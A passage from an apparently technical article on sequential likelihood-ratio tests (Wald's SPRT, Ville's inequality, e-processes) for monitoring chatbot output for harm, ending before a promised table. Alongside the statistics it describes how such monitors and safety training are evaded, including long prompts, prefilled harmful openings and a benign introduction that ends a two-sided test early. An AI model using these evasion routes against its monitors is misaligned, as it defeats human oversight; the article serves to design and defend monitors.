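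The ratio did carry information, though. When Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary answers from the small trained model, its average win rate on two benchmarks rose only from 35.2% to 35.9%. Training on the contrastive answers raised the win rate to 48.0%.

### When the served model is a mixture of two sources

The test reading fits best if the served model really is two sources in one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model in this way, as a weighted sum of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

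p(text) = w × p_H(text) + (1 − w) × p_B(text)

Here w is the weight of the ill-behaved component before there is any text. Each new token then multiplies the odds that the ill-behaved component is at work by p_H / p_B. In logarithms,

log odds now = log odds at the start + log-likelihood ratio of the text so far

so the number that a tester adds up has an exact meaning inside the model.

Suppose the two components have the probabilities of the two-token example and the ill-behaved component starts with a weight w of 1%. At first the served model gives A a probability of 0.206, almost the same as the well-behaved component's 0.20. Each A multiplies the odds in favor of the ill-behaved component by four. After four As in a row, those odds have gone from 1:99 to 256:99, so the ill-behaved component has a weight of 72% and the served model gives A a probability of 0.63 as the next token.

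The text so far includes the prompt, so users can supply the evidence themselves. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the components differ enough, as measured by KL divergence per sentence, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that the model has a positive probability of showing, and longer prompts can make it more probable. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it lowers w, but an attacker can make up for this with more text. In the example, if w is cut from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs only two more As. They also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes the ill-behaved component easier to distinguish. Attackers could then use shorter prompts, but a monitor would also need less text to detect the change.

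The mixture also shows what a decoder ought to do with accumulated evidence. If the aim is to recover the well-behaved component, the exact correction is

p_B = p / (w_now × p_H / p_B + 1 − w_now)

where w_now is the current weight of the ill-behaved component. When w_now is close to zero, the denominator is close to one and almost nothing changes. When w_now is close to one, the formula becomes p × (p_B / p_H), which is the contrastive rule with γ = 1.

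In the example, the exact correction divides the odds of A against B by 1.04 at the start and by 6.9 after the four As. The contrastive rule with γ = 1 divides them by 16 every time, as if the text were certain to come from the ill-behaved component. At the start, this lowers the probability of A to 1.6%, far below the 20% that the well-behaved component gives it. Under this model, a fixed contrast is too strong for almost all ordinary text.

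Real models fit this description only roughly, at best. Any distribution can be split into two components in many ways, and the theory needs a split whose parts differ clearly. Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA models and found that adding badly behaved text to the prompt brought the model's predictions closer to those of an ill-behaved component. But an operator cannot look up the two components of a served model. Most contrastive safety methods use refusing and complying models as stand-ins for these components, and the formula is exact only for the true ones.

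### Steering that waits for a threshold

A decoder can include a real test if it steers only once the evidence passes a cutoff. In *LRT-Diffusion*, Sun and Cheng (2026) built such a system to control simulated robots. It is the closest match to the proposal that steering could come with a stated error rate, though it involves neither language nor harm.

Their controller is a diffusion policy, a program that starts with random numbers and refines them in 50 steps into an action for the robot. At each step it makes two predictions, a background one learned from all the recorded actions and a good one learned from the 20% of actions that seemed most useful. Each prediction defines a bell curve with its own centre. H0 is that the background curve generated the step and H1 is that the good curve did, so rejecting H0 here means moving towards something desirable.

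The program adds up the log ratio of the good curve to the background curve over the steps so far. If this running total is ℓ, the next step uses the centre

background centre + g × (good centre − background centre)

with g = g_max / (1 + e^(−(ℓ − τ)/δ))

τ is the threshold, δ sets how sharply the gate opens, and g_max, normally 1, is the strongest pull allowed. On one task, τ was 5.58 for a target false alarm rate of 10%. With δ = 1, the pull would be 0.4% of its maximum at ℓ = 0, 50% at the threshold and 92% at ℓ = 8. As δ shrinks, the gate approaches a plain yes-or-no test. Because the gate multiplies the pull, the correction is almost zero while the evidence is weak, much like the exact correction for a mixture.

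Sun and Cheng set the threshold τ by simulation. They run the controller 3,000 to 5,000 times on held-out situations and choose τ so that a share alpha of the final totals exceeds it. Steering changes the totals, so they run the gated controller with the same settings as in deployment. The threshold also affects the steering, so they repeat the calculation six times. With 5,000 runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 2 percentage points above the target. That bound is useful for a target of 10%, but too loose to be of much use for their lowest target, 0.1%.

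The meaning of the resulting alpha is less clear. Calibration and deployment follow the same procedure, so if the situations are alike, about a share alpha of all deployed runs will pass the threshold. Alpha is therefore closer to a target steering rate than to an error rate. Sun and Cheng report that the realised rate follows the target closely, but in a separate experiment on one task the rate was 0.05% for a target of 10%. If that figure comes from unsteered runs, the bias from steering could explain it, because steering raises the totals and a threshold based on steered runs would be too high for unsteered ones.

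The next table compares the gate with the usual method, which nudges actions towards higher future reward as estimated by a model called a critic. An action counts as unusual if it is far from the recorded actions in similar situations. Each method uses the setting that gave it the highest return.

| Task and data | Return, gate | Return, critic | Unusual actions, gate | Unusual actions, critic |
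|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 329 | 363 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 558 | 598 | 1.1% | 13.1% |
| Walker2d, replay | 315 | 373 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Hopper, medium | 744 | 1,176 | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,526 | 4,404 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Walker2d, medium | 568 | 2,282 | 10.8% | 5.3% |

On the replay data, the gate lost 7 to 16% of the return and produced far fewer unusual actions. On the medium data it lost much more of the return, and on Walker2d it had both a lower return and more unusual actions. Combining the gate with the critic gave the highest return on all six, but at most about 7% more than the critic alone, and it generally lost the gate's advantage of producing fewer unusual actions.

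Sun and Cheng also tested what happens when the assumptions fail, by tripling the background prediction's noise without recalibrating. The false alarm rate rose to 14.9% for a target of 10% and to 4.6% for a target of 1%. At the 10% target, the return on that task fell from 361 to 71. A language model's operator could have similar problems after updating the model, changing the temperature or gaining a different group of users.

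A version for text would keep γ at zero until the running log-likelihood ratio passed a calibrated threshold. If a chatbot streams its answer, a gate that opens late can't change the early tokens, because the user has already seen them. The robot doesn't have this problem because it acts only after the fiftieth step, so a late gate can still change the action. In these robot experiments, the gate usually opened late, if at all.

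Existing language methods that apply a threshold use scores other than a likelihood ratio. Value-filtered decoding uses a safety classifier. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a detector that compares the probabilities a model assigns to typical refusals and typical agreements as openings to its answer, and flags the prompt if refusals are relatively probable. Its score is a difference of log-probabilities between two sets of openings under one model. The Neyman-Pearson lemma does not cover this detector, because a likelihood ratio compares the same text under two models.

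### How well does a log ratio separate safe answers from unsafe ones?

Even a perfect test of which model wrote a text is only as useful as the link between the models and harm. The best evidence on this link comes from preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The log ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model then serves as a score for that answer, called the implicit reward. SafeDecoding and SecDecoding also compare a model before and after training, in their case safety training, so their contrasts are closely related to the implicit reward.

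Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start from the ideal result of training for both helpfulness and safety. For that ideal model,

log(trained / reference) = (helpfulness − C × unsafe) / b − log Z

where "unsafe" is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, C is the penalty for being unsafe, b controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model, and Z depends only on the prompt. The ratio therefore mixes safety with helpfulness. If C is 2, an unsafe answer with a helpfulness of 3 gets the same score as a safe answer with a helpfulness of 1. A very large C would separate the two kinds of answer, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it makes training unstable. They use a moderate C and reverse the preference in pairs where the better answer is unsafe and the other is safe.

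The constant Z also causes a problem for thresholds. *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains that Z does not matter when comparing answers to the same prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. But a monitor with a single cutoff compares answers to different prompts, whose scores Z can shift by different amounts. The log ratio is still a correct statistic for testing which of the two models wrote the answer, but it lacks a common zero point as a measure of harm.

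*RewardBench* (2024) reports safety results for implicit rewards, from models that are now old. Each test gives a scorer two answers to the same prompt, one that refuses and one that complies, and checks which one scores higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Type | Refusal wins on dangerous requests | Answer wins on harmless requests | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
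| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Classifier | 93.0% | 87.2% | 92.2% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | Log ratio | 82.0% | 90.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Log ratio | 93.0% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| UltraRM-13B | Classifier | 18.0% | 94.8% | 54.3% |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Log ratio | 25.0% | 92.4% | 52.9% |

The harmless requests are the XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones. Qwen's log ratio scored refusing higher than complying for most of them, and Zephyr's scored complying higher for most of the dangerous requests. These ratios apparently measured a general bias toward refusing or complying more than they measured danger. UltraRM has the same fault as Zephyr's ratio, so the fault is not limited to log ratios. In the Tulu family, the safety average rose from 73.3% with 7 billion parameters to 83.9% with 70 billion.

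Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison of the two kinds of score in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained the same six language models on the same preference data in two ways, changing only how the score was computed. One version used the log ratio, and the other used a small added layer that computed a score from the model's internal representation of the answer. On new examples of general chat, the log ratio ranked 64.6% of pairs correctly and the added layer 75.2%. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, accuracy fell to 60.2% for the log ratio and 66.5% for the added layer. The order reversed on mathematics and programming, where the log ratio reached 72.0% and the added layer 62.1%.

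The weakness with rewording was much greater in a controlled experiment. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that express agreement and four that express disagreement, and trained models to prefer the agreeing ones. Both the added layer and the log ratio ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the added layer was still perfect, but the log ratio was right only about 2% of the time. They attribute this to training on a log ratio, which raises the probability of particular tokens and can lower the score of an answer that means the same thing in different words. This would be a serious fault in a safety monitor, since attackers can reword.

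Another of their results is more encouraging. They trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its log ratio identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, although the model could not produce any correct routes. A harmful model might likewise help detect answers it could not write.

None of these studies measures how often a log ratio between a safe and a harmful model would raise false alarms at a given cutoff. Dedicated detectors set a high standard for such a ratio. On answers from Qwen3-8B, the detector in *TRACE* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.975 on one dataset and 0.984 on another. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Doing well on this measure is harder in one respect than doing well on RewardBench's pairs, because the two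 answers can come from different prompts.

A test can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts at a low false alarm rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares detectors of harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, WildGuard, with an AUROC of 0.998, catches 99.6% of harmful prompts, while ShieldGemma, with an AUROC of 0.939, catches only 30.4%.

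## What does Wald's sequential test guarantee?

A chatbot produces its answer one token at a time, and a monitor that waits for the last token may catch harm only after the user has read it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma assumes a fixed amount of data, so it doesn't determine when the monitor should stop reading. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which checks after each observation whether the evidence is strong enough to decide between two hypotheses. The operator chooses both error rates in advance and calculates the thresholds from them with simple arithmetic.

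### The procedure

The operator picks a false alarm rate α and a missed detection rate β, and computes two boundaries from them:

A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

The total starts at zero. After each token, the test does the following:

1. It adds log p_H − log p_B for that token to the total.
2. If the total is at least log A, it declares H1, and the system intervenes.
3. If the total is at most log B, it declares H0 and stops monitoring.
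4. Otherwise it waits for the next token.

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, A is 95 and B is about 0.0505, and their logarithms are 4.55 and −2.99. Accepting the harmful hypothesis takes more evidence than accepting the benign one because the operator has allowed fewer false alarms than missed detections.

The formulas for the SPRT's boundaries don't involve the two models, so the boundaries are the same for any pair of sources. The cutoff of a fixed-length test, in contrast, depends on how benign texts score.

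### Where the boundaries come from

Take all the texts on which the test declares H1. At the moment of the verdict, each has a likelihood ratio of at least A, so the harmful model gives it at least A times the probability that the benign model does. Adding up these probabilities gives 1 − β under the harmful model, because that is the share of harmful texts the test catches, and α under the benign model. Therefore

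1 − β ≥ A × α

The texts on which the test declares H0 have ratios of at most B, and the same addition gives

β ≤ B × (1 − α)

Both inequalities hold exactly for any test that always reaches a verdict. If the ratio always landed precisely on a boundary, they would be equalities, and solving them for A and B gives Wald's formulas. These formulas are approximate because the last token usually carries the ratio past the boundary, by an amount statisticians call the overshoot.

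The two-token example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. Assume each model's predictions are the same at every position. Token A multiplies the ratio by 4 and token B divides it by 4, so the ratio is always a power of 4. It therefore can't stop exactly at the upper threshold of 95 and jumps from 64 to 256. It crosses the lower threshold by falling from 1/16 to 1/64. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give exact error rates for ratios that move in equal steps. By their formulas, the false alarm rate is 0.38% instead of 1%, and the missed detection rate is 1.6% instead of 5%. The test makes fewer errors than the operator asked for, but it needs more text to do so.

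Overshoot doesn't always reduce both error rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) state in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries guarantee a true false alarm rate of at most α / (1 − β), a true missed detection rate of at most β / (1 − α), and a sum of at most α + β. In the example, the limits on the two rates are 1.05% and 5.05%, so one rate can slightly exceed its target if the other is below its own.

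An operator who needs both limits to hold strictly can use 1/α and β as the boundaries. Their logarithms are 4.61 and −3.00, and in the example below the test then reads about half a token more of harmful text. The choice between approximate and strict boundaries hardly matters with targets this small, but it matters more if the operator tolerates a large β. With the approximate boundaries, a β of 50% could let the actual false alarm rate reach twice its target.

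### How many tokens the test needs

The length of the test is random, but Wald found a simple formula for its average. It rests on what is now called Wald's identity:

average total at the end = average number of tokens × average evidence per token

The average total log ratio equals the average log ratio per token times the average number of tokens. This is obvious if the number of tokens is fixed, but it needs an argument here because the test stops when the total is unusually high or low. The total is a sum over positions, and a position contributes only if the test reaches it, which depends only on the earlier tokens. If each token's log ratio is independent of the earlier ones, a position's average contribution is therefore the average log ratio per token times the probability that the test reaches that position. Adding these probabilities over all positions gives the average number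 of tokens.

The average total at the end is easy to find if we ignore overshoot. When the harmful model wrote the text, the test ends at log A with probability 1 − β and at log B with probability β. Dividing by the evidence per token, which is the KL divergence, gives

average length under H1 ≈ [ (1 − β) log A + β log B ] / (average evidence per token under H1)

average length under H0 ≈ [ α log A + (1 − α) log B ] / (average evidence per token under H0)

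In the second formula, the numerator and the denominator are both negative.

Suppose the total evidence rises by an average of 0.1 nats per token on harmful text and falls by an average of 0.1 nats per token on benign text, where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. The rates are equal for simplicity. Under H1, the numerator is 0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99, or about 4.18, so the test needs about 42 tokens. Under H0, the numerator is about −2.91, so the test needs about 29 tokens.

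A fixed-length test reads a set number of tokens and then applies one cutoff. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for the length of the shortest such test when the total behaves like Brownian motion, a continuous random path that approximates the sum of many small steps. By this formula, a fixed-length test with the same error rates as Wald's test needs about 79 tokens.

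| Evidence per token | SPRT, harmful text | SPRT, benign text | Fixed-length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 42 | 29 | 79 |
| 0.01 nats | 418 | 291 | 789 |

In the second row, each token provides a tenth as much evidence, so every test needs ten times as much text. Many chatbot answers are shorter than 418 tokens, and if an answer ends before the total reaches a boundary, the SPRT gives no verdict. The operator must then choose one by some other rule or let the answer through, and the error rates are no longer those set by α and β. Choosing two models that differ clearly on harmful text therefore matters much more than adjusting the boundaries. Cutting α from 1% to 0.1% adds only about 2.2 nats to the evidence the test needs on harmful text.

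The SPRT uses 47% fewer tokens than the fixed-length test on harmful text and 63% fewer on benign text. Doerks and colleagues prove that the saving is always between 36% and 75% when the two error rates are equal. It is 51% at error rates of 5% and 58% at 1%. Savings near 75% are mostly theoretical, since even 70% requires error rates of about two in ten million. When the error rates are very small and very unequal, the saving can almost disappear under whichever hypothesis takes longer to confirm.

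### The optimality theorem

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than an SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, under both H0 and H1. The lecture notes call this unexpectedly strong. It means that a test can't reach harmful verdicts sooner on average by taking longer over benign ones, unless it has a higher error rate.

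The theorem compares tests by their actual error rates. In the two-token example, the SPRT is the fastest test with error rates of 0.38% and 1.6%. Another test might meet the original targets of 1% and 5% with fewer tokens.

It also requires that both distributions be known completely and that the observations be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution whatever came before it. Two language models satisfy the first condition in principle, but their tokens violate the second because each prediction depends on the preceding text. The error inequalities don't need independence, since they only compare the probabilities of whole texts. *Sequential probability ratio test*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, confirms that these inequalities hold for dependent observations and that the formulas for average length do not.

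Even with independent observations, the SPRT is fastest only when one of its two hypotheses is true. For example, with both error rates at 0.1% and an average of 0.1 nats of evidence per token, the SPRT needs about 69 tokens on average under either hypothesis, while the fixed-length test needs 191. If the text instead comes from a source halfway between the two hypotheses, the total drifts neither up nor down. The SPRT then takes about 239 tokens on average under the Brownian approximation, longer than the fixed-length test. The unsteered served model in the two-token example was a source of this kind.

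### A test that never declares a text benign

Setting β to zero in Wald's formulas makes the lower boundary zero and the upper one 1/α. The likelihood ratio never reaches zero as long as the harmful model gives every token a nonzero probability, so this test never accepts H0. It intervenes if the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 100 when α is 1%, and otherwise continues until the answer ends.

The false alarm guarantee for this one-sided test comes from a property of the likelihood ratio when the benign model is writing. Given the text so far, the benign model produces each possible next token with probability p_B, and that token multiplies the ratio by p_H / p_B. The average multiplier is therefore

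sum over tokens of p_B × (p_H / p_B) = sum over tokens of p_H = 1

In the two-token example, the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. The average can be below 1 if the benign model gives some tokens zero probability, which only makes false alarms rarer. The ratio starts at 1, is never negative and does not grow on average while H0 is true. Such a process is called a test martingale, or a test supermartingale if its average can fall.

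*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen et al., 2009) explains a test martingale as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against H0 at the odds H0 implies, never risking more than that dollar. In the two-token example, a gambler who trusts the harmful model puts 80 cents on A and 20 cents on B. The benign model gives A a probability of 0.2, so a fair bet on A pays five times the stake, and the gambler has four dollars if A comes up. A fair bet on B pays 1.25 times the stake, which leaves 25 cents if B comes up. If the benign model is writing, the gambler cannot profit on average, so a fortune of 100 dollars is strong evidence that it isn't.

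Ville showed in 1939 how rare such a fortune is. Under H0, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove it, suppose that the gambler stops betting on reaching 1/α dollars. Stopping doesn't make a fair game profitable, so the gambler's average money after n tokens is still at most one dollar. Some share of benign texts have reached the boundary by then, and on each of them the gambler has at least 1/α dollars. On the rest the gambler has at least nothing. Hence

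1 ≥ (1/α) × (share of benign texts that reach the boundary within n tokens)

and the share is at most α. This is true for every n, so it is also true of texts with no limit on their length.

Ville's inequality allows a check after every token because it bounds the chance that a false alarm ever occurs. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most 50%. If a monitor instead applied a new fixed-length test with a 1% false alarm rate after each token, every check would add another chance of a false alarm, and the overall rate could rise far above 1%.

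Scientists make the same mistake when they collect data until a result becomes significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

Ville's inequality also quantifies weak evidence. In the first section's example, "Use the kill command", the likelihood ratio was 3.2 after the word "kill". Up to 1/3.2, or 31%, of benign texts could reach a ratio that high at some point. The reciprocal of the highest ratio so far is a valid p-value at any point, however often the monitor has checked the ratio.

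The argument does not require tokens to be independent. The benign and harmful probabilities can depend on all the preceding text, as a language model's probabilities do, because the average multiplier is one after any text. The harmful model also does not need to be accurate. If p_H describes harm badly, the test will catch less of it, but the false alarm limit still holds for text that the benign model generates.

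Wald's guarantee requires the likelihood ratio to be unscaled. If a monitor reused a decoder's contrast weight and multiplied each log ratio by γ = 2, the average multiplier in the two-token example would be 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 3.25. The running product would no longer be a test martingale, and the boundary of 1/α would no longer limit false alarms to α. With α at 1%, the squared ratio reaches the boundary of 100 when the unsquared ratio reaches 10. Ville's inequality allows this for up to 10% of benign texts, and in the two-token example it would eventually happen for about 6%. A γ of 0.5 gives an average multiplier of 0.8, which keeps the false alarm limit but discards evidence.

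### How fast the one-sided test is

With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token, the one-sided test needs an average of about log(100) / 0.1, or 46 tokens, to catch harmful text, compared with 42 for the two-sided version. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses Wald's identity to show that this is close to the best possible. Any test that has a false alarm rate of at most α and eventually catches all harmful text needs at least log(1/α) / D observations on average, where D is the KL divergence.

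The missed detection rate is zero only if the text can go on forever, and a chatbot's answers end. Harmful texts take 46 tokens on average to cross the boundary, but the number varies widely. If the total behaves like Brownian motion, about 47% of them are still below the boundary after 40 tokens, 12% after 80 and 1% after 160. If the models differ by 0.01 nats per token, the test would catch only about 35% of harmful answers that are 300 tokens long. The operator sets α, but the missed detection rate then depends on the length of the answers and the difference between the models.

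Overshoot makes the one-sided test more cautious than necessary. In the two-token example, the ratio has to reach 256 to pass 100, so the true false alarm rate is 1/256, or 0.39%. Fischer and Ramdas use the rest of the allowed false alarm rate by capping the ratio at 1/α and then enlarging each multiplier as far as the martingale property permits. In their simulations with normally distributed data and an α of 5%, this reduced the number of observations by 3.4 to 11.8%, with larger reductions when each observation carried more evidence. The calculation requires the distribution of the next multiplier under H0. This distribution is often hard to obtain in statistics, but a language model's is available at every step because p_B gives the probability of every possible next token.

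### Several benign or harmful sources

A coding assistant and a medical assistant both produce benign text but write very differently, so an operator who tests against only one of them may raise false alarms on the other's text. With several benign models, the monitor can compute the harmful model's likelihood ratio against each of them and use the smallest. For example, if an answer about killing a process has a ratio of 200 against a general chat model and 0.5 against a coding model, the monitor uses 0.5 and raises no alarm.

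This minimum is an e-process, which generalises the test martingale to a benign hypothesis that contains many distributions. An e-process is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most one under every distribution in H0 whenever the monitor stops, even if the stopping time depends on the text so far. Ville's inequality applies to it, so the boundary of 1/α still keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, whichever benign model generated the text. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same theory to monitor AI agents.

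This guarantee makes detection slower. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that, for very small α, the time to detection is at least about log(1/α) divided by the KL divergence from the harmful source to the nearest benign one. If the benign sources include a model that writes about laboratory safety, a harmful model that writes about poisons will be hard to distinguish from it and therefore slow to detect, even if it differs greatly from the other benign sources.

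Several harmful sources are easier to handle. The monitor can give each harmful model a fixed share of the initial dollar and add up the winnings. The sum is still a test martingale if the operator chooses the shares before seeing the text. With ten harmful models and equal shares, the combined ratio is never less than a tenth of the best model's ratio. Its logarithm is therefore at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, below the best model's, which takes about 23 extra tokens to make up at 0.1 nats per token. This partly addresses the earlier worry that fraud and poisoning use different vocabularies, since one monitor can cover both without the operator knowing which to expect.

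### Why safety monitoring favours the one-sided test

Wald developed his test for wartime quality control, where every inspection took time and money. Once a batch was declared acceptable, the inspector could move on to the next one. A batch of goods doesn't change after inspection, but a chatbot's answer can become harmful after the test has stopped reading it. In the 42-token example, the two-sided test declares benign text benign and stops after an average of 29 tokens, which is a sentence or two. An answer that opens with a harmless introduction and then gives instructions for making a poison could therefore pass. The chosen β of 5% would not cover this case, because it applies only to texts that the harmful source wrote from the first token.

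An attacker can easily exploit an early verdict, for instance by asking for a paragraph of history before the instructions. The one-sided test never declares an answer benign, so the attacker has no such verdict to wait for. But it has to score every token of a benign answer, which for a 500-token answer is about 17 times as many as a test that stops after 29. If a contrastive decoder runs throughout the answer, it already computes both models' probabilities at every step, and adding them up takes almost no extra compute.

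Even when the test reads to the end, a benign opening can delay the alarm. After 100 benign tokens at −0.1 each, the total is about −10. Harmful text at +0.1 per token must first bring the total back to zero, so the alarm comes after about 146 harmful tokens instead of 46. A related procedure called CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting the total fall below zero, but Ville's limit on false alarms then no longer applies.

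## Which guarantees survive when the data are generated text?

The one-sided test's limit on false alarms holds for dependent, uneven text, provided that the benign model really generates the harmless text. If another source generates it, the limit can fail completely. Wald's formulas for misses and test length are less robust because they also require the harmful model to have written the harmful text from its first token. The length formula further requires evidence to arrive at a steady rate.

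### Tokens that depend on each other

Wald's formula for the average number of tokens assumes that the expected evidence is the same for every token, which is not true of text. The two models may assign very different probabilities to the first word of an answer but nearly identical ones to the words that complete a common phrase.

A weaker identity does hold. At each position, take the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, given the text so far, and add up these numbers until the test stops. If the harmful model wrote the text, then

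average total at the end = average of the accumulated KL divergence

because the next log ratio averages exactly that position's KL divergence, whatever came before. The test therefore still needs about 4.6 nats to reach a boundary of 100, but the identity doesn't say how many tokens will supply them. At 0.2 nats per token it takes 23 tokens, and at 0.02 it takes 230.

The optimality theorem fails for a related reason. With independent tokens, a total of 3 supports the same decision wherever it occurs. In text, a total of 3 is a reason to wait if a revealing passage comes next, but not if the next 50 words are predictable. The best test would adjust its boundaries to what comes next, but the SPRT's boundaries are fixed.

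*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a partial replacement that Lai proved in 1998 for tests that look for a change partway through a sequence. Suppose the average log ratio over a long stretch of harmful text settles to a constant I, which takes the place of the KL divergence. Then, as the permitted false alarm rate α shrinks towards zero, the average delay approaches |log α| / I, and to a first approximation no procedure with the same false alarm rate has a shorter average delay. This result holds in the limit, but many answers end long before the average settles.

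Dependence also extends beyond a single answer. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model as one continuing process, because users choose their prompts in response to earlier answers. The martingale argument still holds in this setting, since it applies after any history, including one the user has shaped. If the monitor updates the ratio for each token the model generates but not for the user's tokens, a false alarm limit of 1% can cover a whole conversation.

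### Evidence that arrives in the first few words

Many contrastive methods compare a model that refuses with one that complies, and such models may differ mostly in how they begin their answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They then compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base versions at each token of those answers. The KL divergence between each pair was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

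Qi and colleagues explain this as a shortcut in training. A base model that has begun to refuse will usually continue refusing. Forcing the Llama 2 base model to start with a phrase such as "I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Training can therefore prevent most harmful answers by changing only the opening. Human-written training examples rarely contain a refusal halfway through a harmful answer, and a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces harmful beginnings that further training could penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so training changes the model's behaviour more at early positions.

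The false alarm limit still holds despite this unevenness, but a stricter limit can require many more tokens. Suppose that harmful text provides 1 nat of evidence at each of its first three tokens and 0.01 nats at each token after that. A test with an α of 5% needs 3.0 nats and stops after three tokens. A test with an α of 1% needs 4.6 nats and stops after about 163. If the evidence arrived at a steady 0.1 nats per token, the stricter test would need only 16 more tokens.

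An attacker who can write the start of the model's answer can also skip the positions where the two models differ most. The safety-trained version of Llama 2 produced harmful content 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% when given the first 40. If a monitor scores these tokens, the false alarm limit no longer applies, because the benign model didn't generate them, but if it ignores them, it loses the most informative positions.

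The KL divergence in these experiments is an average over the tokens that the safety-trained model might write next, but a monitor on harmful text needs the log ratio of the tokens in that text. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured this directly in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to retrain openly available versions of three models, of 8 to 9 billion parameters, that lacked the usual safety guardrails. On 200 unsafe answers, they computed each token's log-probability before retraining minus its log-probability afterwards. This difference is the log-likelihood ratio with the model before retraining as the harmful source.

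Between the 20th and the 100th token of unsafe answers, the ratio averaged 3.3 nats per token after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after a version that presents easier examples first. Even at the lower rate, a test would cross a boundary of 100 in two tokens, so evidence need not run out after the opening. But these answers came from the same collection as the training data, whose unsafe answers DPO explicitly makes less probable, and Kumar and colleagues report no matching figure for safe answers. If retraining also made harmless answers much less probable, the ratio would be high on those too.

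*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B with and without a safety prompt, much as ROSE compares two prompts. On 500 harmful examples, the divergence between the two peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after the thirtieth. It was especially large at words like "Sure" and "Certainly" and at formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks for bold type. Harmless answers use the same formatting, so part of the divergence may have little to do with harm.

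Newer training methods can change where the evidence appears. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers on a safety dataset and very low on general questions. This second pattern would suit a monitor, which should find evidence in harmful text and very little in other text.

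Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. This raised the divergence at later tokens. With 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the rate of harmful answers fell to between 3% and 5%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the network's internal state there. That state separates harmful from harmless answers far more clearly than the state at the last generated token, and increasingly so as the answer gets longer. However, a monitor that uses this state relies on a trained detector rather than a likelihood ratio.

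### Text from a third source

In practice, neither model in the ratio may have written the text. Call the true source q. The average log ratio for the next token is then the sum over tokens of q × log(p_H / p_B). Adding and subtracting log q inside the sum gives

average change per token = KL(q, p_B) − KL(q, p_H)

where KL(q, p) is the average log ratio of q to p when q writes the text. The total drifts upwards if q is closer to the harmful model and downwards if it is closer to the benign one. The formula contains nothing about whether the text is harmful.

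If the drift stays above some positive number and the change from any single token is bounded, the total eventually passes any boundary. A harmless source that writes more like the harmful model will therefore almost surely set off the alarm if it writes for long enough, and a stricter α only delays the alarm.

In the two-token example, the benign model writes A 20% of the time and the harmful model 80%. The next table shows how often harmless sources eventually trigger an alarm whose false alarm rate should be at most 1%.

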